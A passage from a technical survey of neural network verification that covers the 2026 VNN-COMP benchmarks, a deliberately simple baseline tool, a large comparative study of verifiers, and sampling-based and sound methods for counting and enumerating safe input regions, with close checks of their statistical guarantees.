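The percentage also does not measure the networks' robustness. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 instances (63.5%) safe, but the filter had already removed the images with the easiest proofs, so the figure does not apply to photographs in general.

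ViT also illustrates a risk of removing instances with known violations. The tool ACT answered "safe" on all 200 instances, usually within about a second and a half. α,β-CROWN came next with 123 proofs and so scored 61.5 instead of 100. On CIFAR-100, which uses more conventional residual networks, ACT solved only 49 of 200 instances. Its ViT answers may all be correct, and α,β-CROWN's proofs support 123 of them. For the other 77, the absence of a penalty is weak evidence of correctness, because the proposers had already removed the images on which an attack works. They warn in their description that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

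The same filter makes ViT a poor source of test cases for counting. If a thousand restarts of an attack find no violation, the instance's violation rate is probably zero or very close to it, so a method that always returned zero would look accurate. A counting benchmark needs the instances that the filter removed, since those have a violating region to measure.

### Saturation and a deliberately simple tool

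A benchmark is saturated when the best tools solve all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. ACAS Xu is saturated for the decision problem, since three tools solved all 186 instances in 2026. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT now settle many of the instances in about two seconds.

Other benchmarks show the same pattern as ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, nine tools solved all 60 instances. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, also completed most of these benchmarks and came second overall.

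Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, to distinguish easy benchmarks from those that only the best tools saturate. SuperSimple first runs a projected gradient descent attack. If that fails, it applies CROWN and then α-CROWN, which adjusts the linear functions to tighten the bounds. If the bounds still don't prove the property, it answers "unknown". It never splits the problem, unlike the leading tools, which rely on branch and bound, and it ran on the machine without a graphics processor. Kaulen reasons that a benchmark has little value for measuring progress if such a tool solves almost all of it.

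| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | Top scorer: proofs | Top scorer: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 | 29 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 | 127 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 161 | 662 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 139 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN (taxiing) | 60 | 14 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
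| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 35 | 139 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 33 | 127 | 33 |

SuperSimple solved all but one of the 150 MalBeWare instances and beat Vibecheck, so a high score on that benchmark is not evidence of an advanced method. The best tools solve every instance of ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, while SuperSimple solves only half of ACAS Xu and a quarter of LinearizeNN. These two benchmarks still show whether a tool can do more than compute one set of bounds, but they cannot rank the tools that can.

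SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, partly because the proposers had removed the instances that CROWN could prove, and CROWN is the first of SuperSimple's two bounding techniques. Hardware may also have contributed. α,β-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, proved some TinyImageNet instances in under a second, which suggests that these instances need little or no splitting.

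SuperSimple was much better at finding violations than at proving safety. Across the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs for α,β-CROWN. A standard attack was enough to find a violation in most of the instances known to have one.

A counterexample and a proof earn the same 10 points. On the CORA benchmark, nnenum and SuperSimple each proved 21 instances safe, but SuperSimple also found 126 counterexamples and nnenum found one. SuperSimple scored 96.7 and nnenum scored 14.5. Anyone choosing a verifier to call inside an enumeration method should look at the counts of proofs and counterexamples separately, because the method needs proofs to close its safe boxes and a high score may come mostly from a good attack.

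Totals across benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. More than half of the instances it solved were from safeNLP, and without that benchmark its success rate falls to 32%.

ACAS Xu is far from saturated for counting and enumeration, because a counter must still check many smaller boxes. Faster verifiers shorten each check, so a run time published for an exact counter in 2023 may reflect the verifier inside it as much as the counting method.

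### The comparison by König and colleagues

When the competition began, developers mostly decided for themselves how to test their tools. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) criticised this practice, arguing that researchers evaluated methods on a small number of benchmarks, often created solely to test the method in question. It was also often unclear how they had chosen the baselines, the older methods used for comparison. As a result, researchers claimed that several methods were state of the art although no one had compared them directly.

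Critics of the competition object that its ranking suggests one tool is best overall, when a tool with a low total score may solve instances that no other tool can. They also object that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their settings, whereas an ordinary user runs a tool with its default settings.

Their own study collected 79 image classifiers from public repositories, 41 trained on the digits of MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. It tested local robustness on 100 images per network. The main analysis let each pixel change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 255 steps of brightness. Eight complete verifiers ran with default settings, five on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-processor time.

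König (2025) gives detailed results in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the study. For the ReLU networks without pooling layers, they were as follows:

| Verifiers | Images | Instances | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on ordinary processors | MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five on ordinary processors | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
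| Three on graphics processors | MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three on graphics processors | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

The gap between the last two columns shows that the choice of verifier mattered a great deal, but it does not prove that the tools had different strengths, because one tool that solves almost nothing can bring the last column close to zero. To examine this, the study calculated each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that a group of tools would no longer solve if that tool were removed. It also used the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over all the groups it could be added to. On these measures, the leading tools complemented one another and none dominated consistently. The same was true of the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

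For networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the ranking of verifiers reversed between two image collections. Of the tested tools that run on ordinary processors, only VeriNet could handle these networks. It solved 556 of 600 instances on MNIST, while the two suitable graphics-processor tools solved 319 between them. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved none and those tools solved 497. König and colleagues saw major potential in running several verifiers side by side or choosing one to suit the instance.

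The table also combines proofs of robustness with violations, and their proportions differ between the collections. On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 instances solved on graphics processors were proofs of robustness. On CIFAR-10, 2,262 of the 2,364 were violations. Although the solved percentages are close, 92% and 95%, the MNIST figure mostly reflects the ability to prove safety and the CIFAR-10 figure mostly reflects the ability to find counterexamples.

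The study is a limited guide to today's tools. It covers only local robustness of image classifiers, and its verifiers date from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions. Some of them did not return counterexamples by default, so when tools contradicted each other, the claimed violation could not always be checked. Instances with unchecked violations were recorded as safe.

### What competition practice has changed since

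The range of tests has grown. König counted 12 benchmarks in the 2022 competition, half of them about the robustness of image classifiers. The 2026 competition had 30, with 553 networks for tasks including power grids, aircraft maintenance and control. This largely answers the complaint about small sets of benchmarks made for a single method, although participants still propose many of the competition's benchmarks.

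SuperSimple addresses the complaint about baselines, at least within the competition. Its code is public, its method can be described in three steps, and it runs under the same limits as every other tool. Developers can now report how much a new method gains over plain bounds and a standard attack, instead of comparing it with a convenient older tool.

The organisers also publish every tool's result and run time on every instance, so anyone can calculate marginal contributions. The official ranking still adds up scores, and in 2026 the results looked closer to dominance by one tool than those König and colleagues had found. Even so, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples on TinyImageNet and α,β-CROWN found 38, so Vibecheck found at least one that α,β-CROWN missed.

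Tuning has changed less. VNN-COMP asks proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed, and Kaulen and colleagues explain that participants fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. This prevents developers from fitting a tool to particular images, but they can still fit it to the type of network and property. This procedure makes no difference for ACAS Xu, whose 186 instances are always the same. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version for reproducing its competition results and directs other users to the main one. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say their tool runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks without tuning.

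A researcher who builds a counter around one of these verifiers is in the same position as König's ordinary user. The counter generates boxes that are smaller than the original input sets and often lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Nobody has tuned the verifier for these boxes, so its competition score may not reliably predict how it will perform on them.

For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, less tuning of tools, more rigorous tests of soundness, and the use of known correct answers where they exist. Kaulen and colleagues made the same suggestions a year earlier. Editions are hard to compare without a fixed set of benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's overall score rose from 1,566.9 in 2025 to 2,344.0 in 2026, but the maximum also rose from 1,600 to 2,400 because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks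 to 24. Its score was about 98% of the maximum in both years.

The organisers eventually want to require any tool that answers "safe" to supply a proof that others can check. At present, only a reported violation comes with evidence. Checkable proofs would settle the 77 ViT instances on which ACT's answer lacks support from α,β-CROWN, and would let the developers of enumeration methods confirm a safe region without trusting the verifier that produced it.

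## Counting and enumerating by sampling

An exact counter is slow because it needs a verifier's proof for every box. Luca Marzari and colleagues developed three methods that replace most of these proofs with random samples. CountingProVe (from their 2023 counting paper) estimates the violation rate. ε-ProVe (from the enumeration paper) and RF-ProVe (from the 2026 paper on preimages) return lists of regions. Boetius and colleagues use the term "probably sound" for methods whose guarantees are probabilistic.

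A list of regions can include inputs that don't belong or omit inputs that do. Both enumeration methods come with a theorem about each kind of error, but the experiments used settings that do not meet the conditions for the guarantee about omissions.

### CountingProVe

CountingProVe repeats one procedure many times. Each repetition starts with the whole input box and tries to count the violations exactly. If the count does not finish within a fraction of a second, the program finds violations by random sampling and cuts the box at their median along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side. It keeps one side, chosen at random with equal probability, and continues cutting, taking the inputs in turn, until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, this box should hold about 1/2^s of the violations, so the program multiplies the count by 2^s to estimate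 the total.

Suppose a box contains 1,000 grid points, of which 120 are violations, and the first cut leaves 60 violations on each side. Whichever side the program keeps, it counts 60 and doubles this to get the correct total of 120. The two sides can differ in size, because only the violations have to be balanced. If the cut leaves 80 violations on one side and 40 on the other, the estimate is either 160 or 80, both of which are wrong, although their average is still 120.

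The estimate is correct on average wherever the cuts are made. Each violation has a 1/2 chance of surviving each random choice, so it reaches the final box with probability 1/2^s, and multiplying by 2^s cancels this out. Marzari and colleagues adapted the approach from research on counting the solutions of logical formulas. In that field, *From Sampling to Model Counting* (Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) turned the results of a local search that had no guarantees into guaranteed bounds on the number of solutions.

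A correct average does not make any single estimate a lower bound. CountingProVe therefore multiplies each estimate by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number, and this lowers the average to 2^(−β) times the true violation rate. Markov's inequality then limits how often an estimate can be too high. If a quantity is never negative and has average A, it can exceed a value v in at most a share A/v of cases, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above A. Here v is the true rate and A is 2^(−β) times the true rate, so

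P(one estimate is too high) ≤ 2^(−β).

The program returns the lowest of t estimates, which is too high only if all t of them are. The repetitions are independent, so

P(the result is a correct lower bound) ≥ 1 − 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350. One repetition gives almost no assurance, because the bound on the probability of failure is 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%. With 350 repetitions, βt is 7, so the probability of failure is at most 2^(−7), or 1/128, and the confidence is at least 99.2%.

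The program runs again with the postcondition reversed to get a lower bound on the safe rate. Subtracting this from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. The paper reports 99% confidence for the interval between the two bounds, the same as for each bound alone, but the interval is wrong if either bound is wrong. With two independent runs, the guaranteed confidence is (127/128)², or 98.4%. Increasing t from 350 to 383 would raise it to 99%.

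The factor 2^(−β) also limits how narrow the interval can be. Suppose every cut is perfectly balanced and the true violation rate is v. The lower end is then 2^(−β)v and the upper end is 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − v), so the width is 1 − 2^(−β) for any v. For β = 0.02, this is 1.4 percentage points. Many of the ACAS Xu networks have violation rates about that size or smaller on property 2, which helps to explain why CountingProVe's intervals could not separate the safe network 3_3 from 3_2. A width of 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence would require a β of about 0.0014 and about 4,850 repetitions.

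Users can also run fewer repetitions and accept a wider interval. With β = 1.5 and five repetitions, the confidence is still above 99%, but the formula gives a width of 64.6 points. Marzari and colleagues tried these settings on one of their two-input random networks and obtained an interval 65 points wide.

Poorly balanced cuts widen the interval further without affecting the confidence. If every cut left 49% of the violations on one side and 51% on the other, a repetition that kept the 49% side 17 times in a row would produce only 0.98¹⁷, or 71%, of the right answer. The program returns its lowest estimate. Marzari and colleagues therefore set the sample for each median at 1.5 million or 3 million violations. If sampling finds fewer, the program uses those or cuts at random.

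To save time, they also made 17 or 45 cuts before attempting the first exact count. Any exact counter can do the final step. Three of them produced identical intervals when run with the same random seed.

### ε-ProVe

CountingProVe returns two percentages but does not identify where in the input space the safe or unsafe regions lie. ε-ProVe records every box it reaches a decision on, so it outputs a list of regions, whose sizes also add up to an estimate of the safe rate.

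The program first rewrites the property, if necessary, so that an input is safe when a single output is at least zero. It then draws n random inputs from a box and records the lowest and highest outputs. If the lowest is at least zero, it lists the box as safe. If the highest is below zero, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on both parts. Marzari and colleagues allowed at most 18 successive cuts. A box that still has both safe and unsafe samples after that goes on neither list.

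This resembles branch and bound, except that branch and bound uses sound bounds, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation. Here, the range between the lowest and highest sampled outputs is usually narrower than the true range, so a box can pass the test even though it contains violations. Marzari and colleagues describe the result as a lower estimate of the safe region. Leaving out the small mixed boxes does make the list smaller, but the sampling test can add unsafe inputs to it.

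#### The Wilks bound

The guarantee for each box comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Let p be the share of a box that is safe. A random input is safe with probability p, so n independent inputs are all safe with probability pⁿ. If p is below some threshold R, this probability is below Rⁿ. Therefore

P(a box that is less than R safe passes the test) < Rⁿ,

and the test has a confidence of 1 − Rⁿ.

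Wilks stated the result in terms of the lowest value in a sample. Suppose all possible outputs are ranked from highest to lowest, with each one's position written as a number between 0 and 1. The positions of n random outputs are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however the outputs are distributed. The lowest output in the sample has the largest position, which is below R only if all n positions are. This happens with probability Rⁿ. The bound requires no knowledge of the network, so it applies to networks of any size with any activation function.

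The paper's toy example, which declares a box safe after two samples, illustrates the method but would be useless as evidence. For R = 99.5%, two samples give a confidence of 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. To reach 99.9% for one box, n must satisfy 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.001, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.995) ≈ 1,379.

A list with thousands of boxes needs more samples per box, because each box adds another chance of error. If m boxes must all meet the threshold with an overall confidence of 99.9%, then (1 − Rⁿ)^m must be at least 0.999. For m = 10,000, Rⁿ can be at most about 10⁻⁷, so n must be at least 3,216. Marzari and colleagues give 3,250 as sufficient and used 3,500. Because n grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes, extending the guarantee to more boxes takes few extra samples per box.

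They take m to be the number of boxes on the longer of the two lists. But an unsuitable box can pass at any test, including tests on boxes that the program later cuts, so m should be the number of boxes tested. With 3,500 samples per box, the overall confidence stays at 99.9% for up to about 41,600 tests. Up to 18 successive cuts can produce as many as 524,287 boxes to test, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to 98.7%. About 4,000 samples per box would restore 99.9% in this worst case.

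#### What a box with 99.5% safety can contain

The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each listed box to violate the property. In the paper's supplement, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned for one random network and found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. They mistakenly gave the expected maximum as 0.05%, but 1 − 0.995 is 0.5%, so both rates are less than a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

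A box can easily pass if only a tiny share of its inputs violate the property. If that share is v, the box passes with probability (1 − v)^3500, which is about one in 40 million for v = 0.5% and about one half for v = 0.02%, or one input in 5,000. The boxes with violation rates of 0.031% and 0.0488% had a 34% and an 18% chance of passing, respectively.

Where violations are rare, a limit of 0.5% may exclude very little. ACAS Xu network 4_9 violates property 2 on about 0.15% of the input set, according to the paper's sampling estimate. A list with one box covering the entire input set would therefore satisfy the guarantee, despite including every violation. In practice, 3,500 samples from that box would almost certainly include a violation, and the program would then cut the box, but the theorem alone does not rule out such a list.

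The bound covers how much of a box is unsafe, but not how badly the network fails there. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes the Wilks guarantee as weaker than other probabilistic ones for this reason. In principle, an output outside the sampled range could be outside it by any amount. The paper adds bounds on the size of the error from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, and uses them to estimate the range of each neuron inside a network. The size of a failure does not affect enumeration, which depends only on whether an input violates the property, but it matters to an engineer judging how serious the remaining 0.5% could be.

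#### Where to cut

The choice of cut greatly affects the number of boxes but not their safety. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules and adopted one that selects the input and position to best separate the safe samples from the violations. On ACAS Xu network 2_1, this rule gave 2,462 safe boxes, while choosing an input at random and cutting at the median of the safe samples gave 22,853. A list that long is hard for a person to read or for a shield to search, and RF-ProVe is meant to produce shorter ones.

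### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe's boxes all come from one sequence of cuts, so they never overlap, and an awkward early cut can break a large safe region into many pieces. RF-ProVe, short for Random Forest Property Verifier, makes many separate divisions of the input set and takes the best boxes from each. On the VCAS networks, Marzari and colleagues needed 15 boxes on average with RF-ProVe and 122 with ε-ProVe for about the same coverage.

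A decision tree divides the input set through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold. The inputs that give the same answers to all the questions on a path form a box, called a leaf. An ordinary random forest trains many such trees on slightly different data and lets them vote on how to classify a new input. RF-ProVe drops the vote and uses the leaves themselves:

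1. It draws 20,000 random inputs and runs the network on each to see whether the output is in the target set. Inputs that pass are called positive.
2. It trains trees on random selections from these inputs, choosing each threshold so that the two sides are as uniform as possible. No path may have more than five questions.
3. From each tree, it takes the leaves that contain only positive training inputs.
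4. It draws n new inputs from each of these boxes and discards the box if any of them is not positive. A box that already contains at least n training inputs skips this step.
5. It removes duplicate boxes, estimates how much of the target set the remaining boxes cover, and stops when the coverage reaches the user's goal.

The resampling in step 4 matters because a leaf with only a few training inputs can look uniform by chance. When Marzari and colleagues left this step out, the impurity of the result rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on both Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin. On Cartpole it rose only from 0.3% to 0.39%.

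#### The purity guarantee

RF-ProVe uses the same Wilks bound as ε-ProVe. With R = 99.5% and a 0.1% chance of error, it needs n = 1,379 positive samples for each box. This supports the claim that any one box chosen in advance and then resampled is at least 99.5% pure. Marzari and colleagues state the guarantee for the whole result, which requires more than this bound provides.

The first is that RF-ProVe, unlike ε-ProVe, does not raise n as the number of boxes grows. For Dubins Rejoin it returned 136 boxes. If each has a 99.9% chance of meeting the threshold, the chance that all of them do is only guaranteed to be at least 0.999¹³⁶, or 87%, even without counting the candidates that failed the test. Using about 2,360 samples per box would raise the guarantee for all 136 to 99.9%.

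Boxes from different trees can also overlap, but the proof treats the sum of their volumes as the volume of their union. For example, two boxes of volume 1 might share 0.9 of their volume, and each might contain 0.005 of impure volume, all in the part they do not share. Their union then has a volume of 1.1 and contains 0.01 of impure volume, or 0.91%, although each box meets the 0.5% limit.

Finally, a box skips the resampling if it holds at least 1,379 of the 20,000 training inputs. The Wilks bound assumes that the samples are independent of the choice of box, but the tree chooses a box because the training inputs in it are all positive, so using those inputs again to confirm the box can make it look purer than it is. The boxes that skip resampling usually take up about 7% or more of the input set. They are the largest on the list, so an error in one of them would affect the total most.

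None of this shows that the results were impure. The highest average impurity that Marzari and colleagues measured with RF-ProVe on the four tasks was 0.3%, which is within the limit. Resampling every box, raising n and measuring the purity of the union directly could close all three gaps with little extra computation.

### Whether the coverage theorems apply

Coverage depends on everything a method has missed, so it can't be checked one box at a time, as purity can. Both papers give a theorem that the listed boxes cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the true region, where d is the number of inputs and k describes how large the pieces of that region are compared with the method's smallest boxes. This fraction shrinks quickly as d grows. Each theorem's conditions can be compared with the experimental settings.

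#### ε-ProVe

Let ε be the shortest side that a box may have, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. The smallest box then has volume ε^d. The theorem requires

R > 1 − ε^d.

The condition prevents ε-ProVe from including a small safe region in a larger box that it lists as unsafe. If all n samples from a box are violations, the Wilks bound still allows up to 1 − R of the box to be safe, which is 0.5% for R = 99.5%. A box listed as unsafe could therefore contain a safe region with a volume below 0.5% of the input set without contradicting the bound. The condition excludes this by making the smallest boxes larger than 1 − R.

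With R = 99.5%, the smallest box must fill more than 0.5% of the input set. Eighteen halvings leave boxes of volume 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.0004%, which is too small by a factor of 1,300. This R allows at most seven halvings. Allowing all 18 would require R above 99.9996%. For 10,000 boxes, the Wilks bound would then require about 4.2 million samples per box instead of 3,500.

The actual boxes can be even smaller, because the splitting rule that Marzari and colleagues use does not cut boxes in half. They extend the theorem to other rules that leave each part with at least a fixed fraction of the box, but they describe no such minimum for the rule they use. One box returned for a two-input random network has sides of about 0.0002 and 0.0004, so its area is nearly 50 times smaller than 18 halvings could produce.

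The theorem also assumes that the safe region can be divided exactly into boxes whose sides are all at least 3ε. On a continuous domain this is usually impossible, because the region's borders run at an angle to the axes. On a grid, an exact division exists, but some boxes may be only one grid step wide, which would require ε to be at most a third of a grid step. Other shapes would fit better, but lmarza's *ProbVerNet*, the code repository for these methods, lists boxes as the only shape supported so far.

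#### RF-ProVe

RF-ProVe's theorem divides the input set into a grid of cells with side length ξ = 2^(−D), where D is the maximum depth of the trees. It requires enough training inputs for each cell in the target region to receive at least n of them. In d dimensions a cell has volume ξ^d, so the number of training inputs must be greater than n/ξ^d. With 20% more than this, the chance that a particular cell receives too few is about one in ten billion.

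Marzari and colleagues used a depth of five, so ξ is 1/32 and the number of cells is 32^d. With n = 1,379, the condition requires the following:

| Inputs that vary | Example | Cells | Training inputs required | Training inputs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32 | 44,000 | – |
| 3 | VCAS | 32,768 | 45 million | 20,000 |
| 4 | Cartpole | 1.0 million | 1.4 billion | 20,000 |
| 8 | Lunar Lander, Dubins Rejoin | 1.1 trillion | 1.5 quadrillion | 20,000 |

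A sample of 20,000 would be too small even for a network with one input. On Cartpole, a cell receives 0.02 training inputs on average, but the theorem requires 1,379. Marzari and colleagues chose 20,000 after finding in experiments that larger samples brought little improvement, and they note that no formula determines the right number. Lemma 3 in the same paper gives a sufficient number, but it is far too large to use.

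Two further assumptions in the proof conflict with the algorithm as described. The proof requires every threshold to lie on the grid of cells, but RF-ProVe chooses thresholds to separate the training data. The proof also requires every leaf to be uniform, but a tree with at most five splits on any path has at most 32 leaves, and some of them will usually be mixed. RF-ProVe discards mixed leaves, along with any positive inputs in them, and relies on other trees to recover those inputs.

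#### Coverage as a measurement

For both methods, the coverage reported in the experiments is an empirical finding that the theorems do not guarantee. It can still be measured accurately by drawing new random inputs, keeping those that belong to the target set and counting how many fall inside the listed boxes. RF-ProVe does this after every tree. If 10,000 inputs from the target set give a coverage of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points.

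Such a measurement applies only to the network and input set it was made on. A theorem would also cover other networks, including one whose safe region consists of many small pieces that 20,000 random inputs would miss. Benchmarks with a few large regions are easier. In an experiment on synthetic data, Marzari and colleagues kept the training sample at 20,000 while raising the number of inputs from 2 to 30, and coverage stayed above 75%. For 30 inputs and the smaller n of 200 used there, the theorem would have required about 3 × 10⁴⁷ training inputs at a depth of five. The regions in this test were evidently much easier to find than the worst case the theorem must cover, so good results on it cannot show how RF-ProVe would perform on scattered regions.

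### When the list only guides a search

Whether purity or coverage matters more depends on how people use the list. If a robot may act freely inside the regions listed as safe, impure regions are the dangerous error, and incomplete coverage only makes the robot more cautious. If a shield blocks actions inside the regions listed as unsafe, missing regions are the dangerous error.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses a method based on RF-ProVe to find the regions where a certificate fails. The training program checks each state drawn from these regions before using it, so impure boxes only waste samples. Missing a region is a bigger problem, because the training does not correct the failures inside it. When the program stops finding failures, a formal verifier checks the certificate over the entire set of states and returns a counterexample if any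 failure remains. Poor coverage can therefore require extra rounds of training and verification, but it cannot cause a faulty certificate to pass the final check.

The experiments also compared this approach with plain random sampling, using the same training updates and verifier. For a simulated robot arm with six state variables, sampling from the listed regions produced a verified certificate after about 2,100 iterations, while random sampling did not produce one within 5,000. The gain was smaller for a pendulum with two state variables, where sampling from the listed regions took about 1,560 iterations and random sampling took about 1,930.

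On the cart-pole task, the boxes fit the curved borders of the failing regions poorly, and much of their volume was useless for training. The certified region covered 45.0% of the feasible states, compared with 45.9% using an ordinary attack, although the enumeration method needed fewer calls to the verifier.

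## Sound approximations of the safe set

A box that passes 3,500 random tests may still contain violations. Other methods accept a region only after proving that every input in it belongs to the target set. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) described the first version of PREMAP, which returns such regions. Probabilistic Verification (PV), the branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, returns guaranteed bounds on a probability.

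A sound approximation of a set can err in only one direction. An under-approximation may miss part of the set but contains nothing outside it, while an over-approximation contains the whole set but may include other inputs. Every input in an under-approximation of the safe set is therefore safe, as is every input outside an over-approximation of the unsafe set.

### How PREMAP builds a region

PREMAP starts by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the weighted sum z at a neuron can be anywhere from −1 to 3, so the neuron may be active or inactive. Over this range, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line 0.75z + 0.75, which joins the two ends of its graph, and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. For any range from l to u that includes zero, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

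Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 3 and the output 1 − ReLU(x), where the target is any output of at least zero. The true preimage runs from −1 to 1. The upper line gives

1 − ReLU(x) ≥ 0.25 − 0.75x,

and the right-hand side is at least zero for x up to 1/3. PREMAP would return the interval from −1 to 1/3, which is two thirds of the preimage. Every input in it certainly belongs, because the real output is never below the linear bound.

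In a larger network, PREMAP substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This produces one linear lower bound for each condition on the output. The inputs in the box for which every bound is at least zero form a polytope inside the preimage.

In the parking test, the first lot is the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1. The network assigns a point to this lot if the lot's score is the highest of the four. Zhang and colleagues obtain −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 as a lower bound on the first lot's score minus the second's. At (0.5, 0.5) the bound is 1.42, so the first lot is guaranteed to score higher than the second there. At (0.9, 0.5) the bound is −0.23, so the first polytope excludes this point even though it lies in the first lot.

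### Enlarging the regions

The slope affects the size of the polytope but not its soundness. If the output in the one-input example were ReLU(x) + 0.5, a slope of 1 would certify only inputs above −0.5, while a slope of 0 would certify the whole range. PREMAP searches for the slopes that give the largest volume, which it estimates from the share of random inputs that fall inside the polytope. This share changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot improve it directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test for each input with a smooth score between 0 and 1.

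PREMAP then picks the part of the input set where the estimated gap between the preimage and the polytope is largest, splits that part in two, and builds a new polytope in each half. It repeats this until it reaches a coverage target or an iteration limit. A user can stop it earlier and still have sound regions.

The cut can be on an input or on a neuron. For an input cut, PREMAP tries cutting on each input and keeps the one with the best smooth score. The score is also higher for cuts that bring the bounds closer to certifying something, which helps early on, when the polytope is often empty. On the three learned controllers, this rule reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% on average compared with an earlier rule based only on the volume gained.

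When PREMAP cuts on a neuron, it chooses the one whose two states divide the part most evenly. In the example with output 1 − ReLU(x), the cut separates the inputs below zero, where the output is exactly 1, from those above, where it is exactly 1 − x. The two regions together then cover the whole preimage.

Input cuts worked better when the network had few inputs. On small input boxes, they needed 3 polytopes for Cartpole and 2 for Dubins Rejoin, while neuron cuts needed 106 and 226. One input cut can fix the state of several neurons at once. For images with 784 pixels, however, testing a cut on every input can exhaust a graphics processor's memory, so Zhang and colleagues used neuron cuts instead.

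Neuron cuts also require more care to stay sound. A first-layer neuron divides the inputs along a plane, but a deeper neuron divides them along a bent surface. Zhang and colleagues replace this surface with a plane and write that any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds can be used. This keeps the polytopes from overlapping but does not by itself make them sound. Some inputs could land on the "inactive" side although the neuron is active for them, and the bounds computed for that side would not apply. Input cuts do not have this problem. A sound version of neuron cuts would require the neuron's lower bound to be at least zero on one side and its upper bound to be at most zero on the other, and would exclude the strip between the two planes.

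### Certain regions, estimated coverage

PREMAP uses sampling to choose slopes and cuts, but not to determine whether an input belongs to a region. An unlucky sample leads to a smaller polytope or a less useful cut. Coverage, however, is estimated from random inputs. It is the volume of the returned regions divided by the volume of the true preimage, and PREMAP estimates both volumes because the preimage's is unknown and the regions' takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

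The difference between an exact and an estimated volume matters when proving that a network behaves correctly on at least 90% of an input box. The volume of the box is known, so the exact volume of an under-approximation would give a guaranteed lower bound on the safe rate. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as exact, but their published algorithm compares an estimated volume with the threshold. Their Cartpole and Lunar Lander runs both ended at 90.0% for a threshold of 90%. An estimate from 10,000 samples would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could be slightly below the threshold. The VCAS result of 90.8% has a wider margin.

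Calculating the polytopes' volumes exactly would close this gap but require more computation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) instead adds confidence intervals for the volumes. Its tool, PREMAP2, can also weight inputs by how likely they are.

### PREMAP's results

Zhang and colleagues set a coverage target of 90% for under-approximations in the parking and VCAS tests and 75% for the learned controllers. For over-approximations, where coverage is above 100%, the targets were 110% and 125% respectively. The controller results below are for the widest input boxes.

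| Test | Under: polytopes | Under: coverage | Under: time | Over: polytopes | Over: coverage | Over: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s | 4 | 108.1% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS (average) | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 s |
| Cartpole | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s | 22 | 124.6% | 11 s |
| Lunar Lander | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s | 90 | 124.9% | 72 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s | 43 | 124.4% | 42 s |

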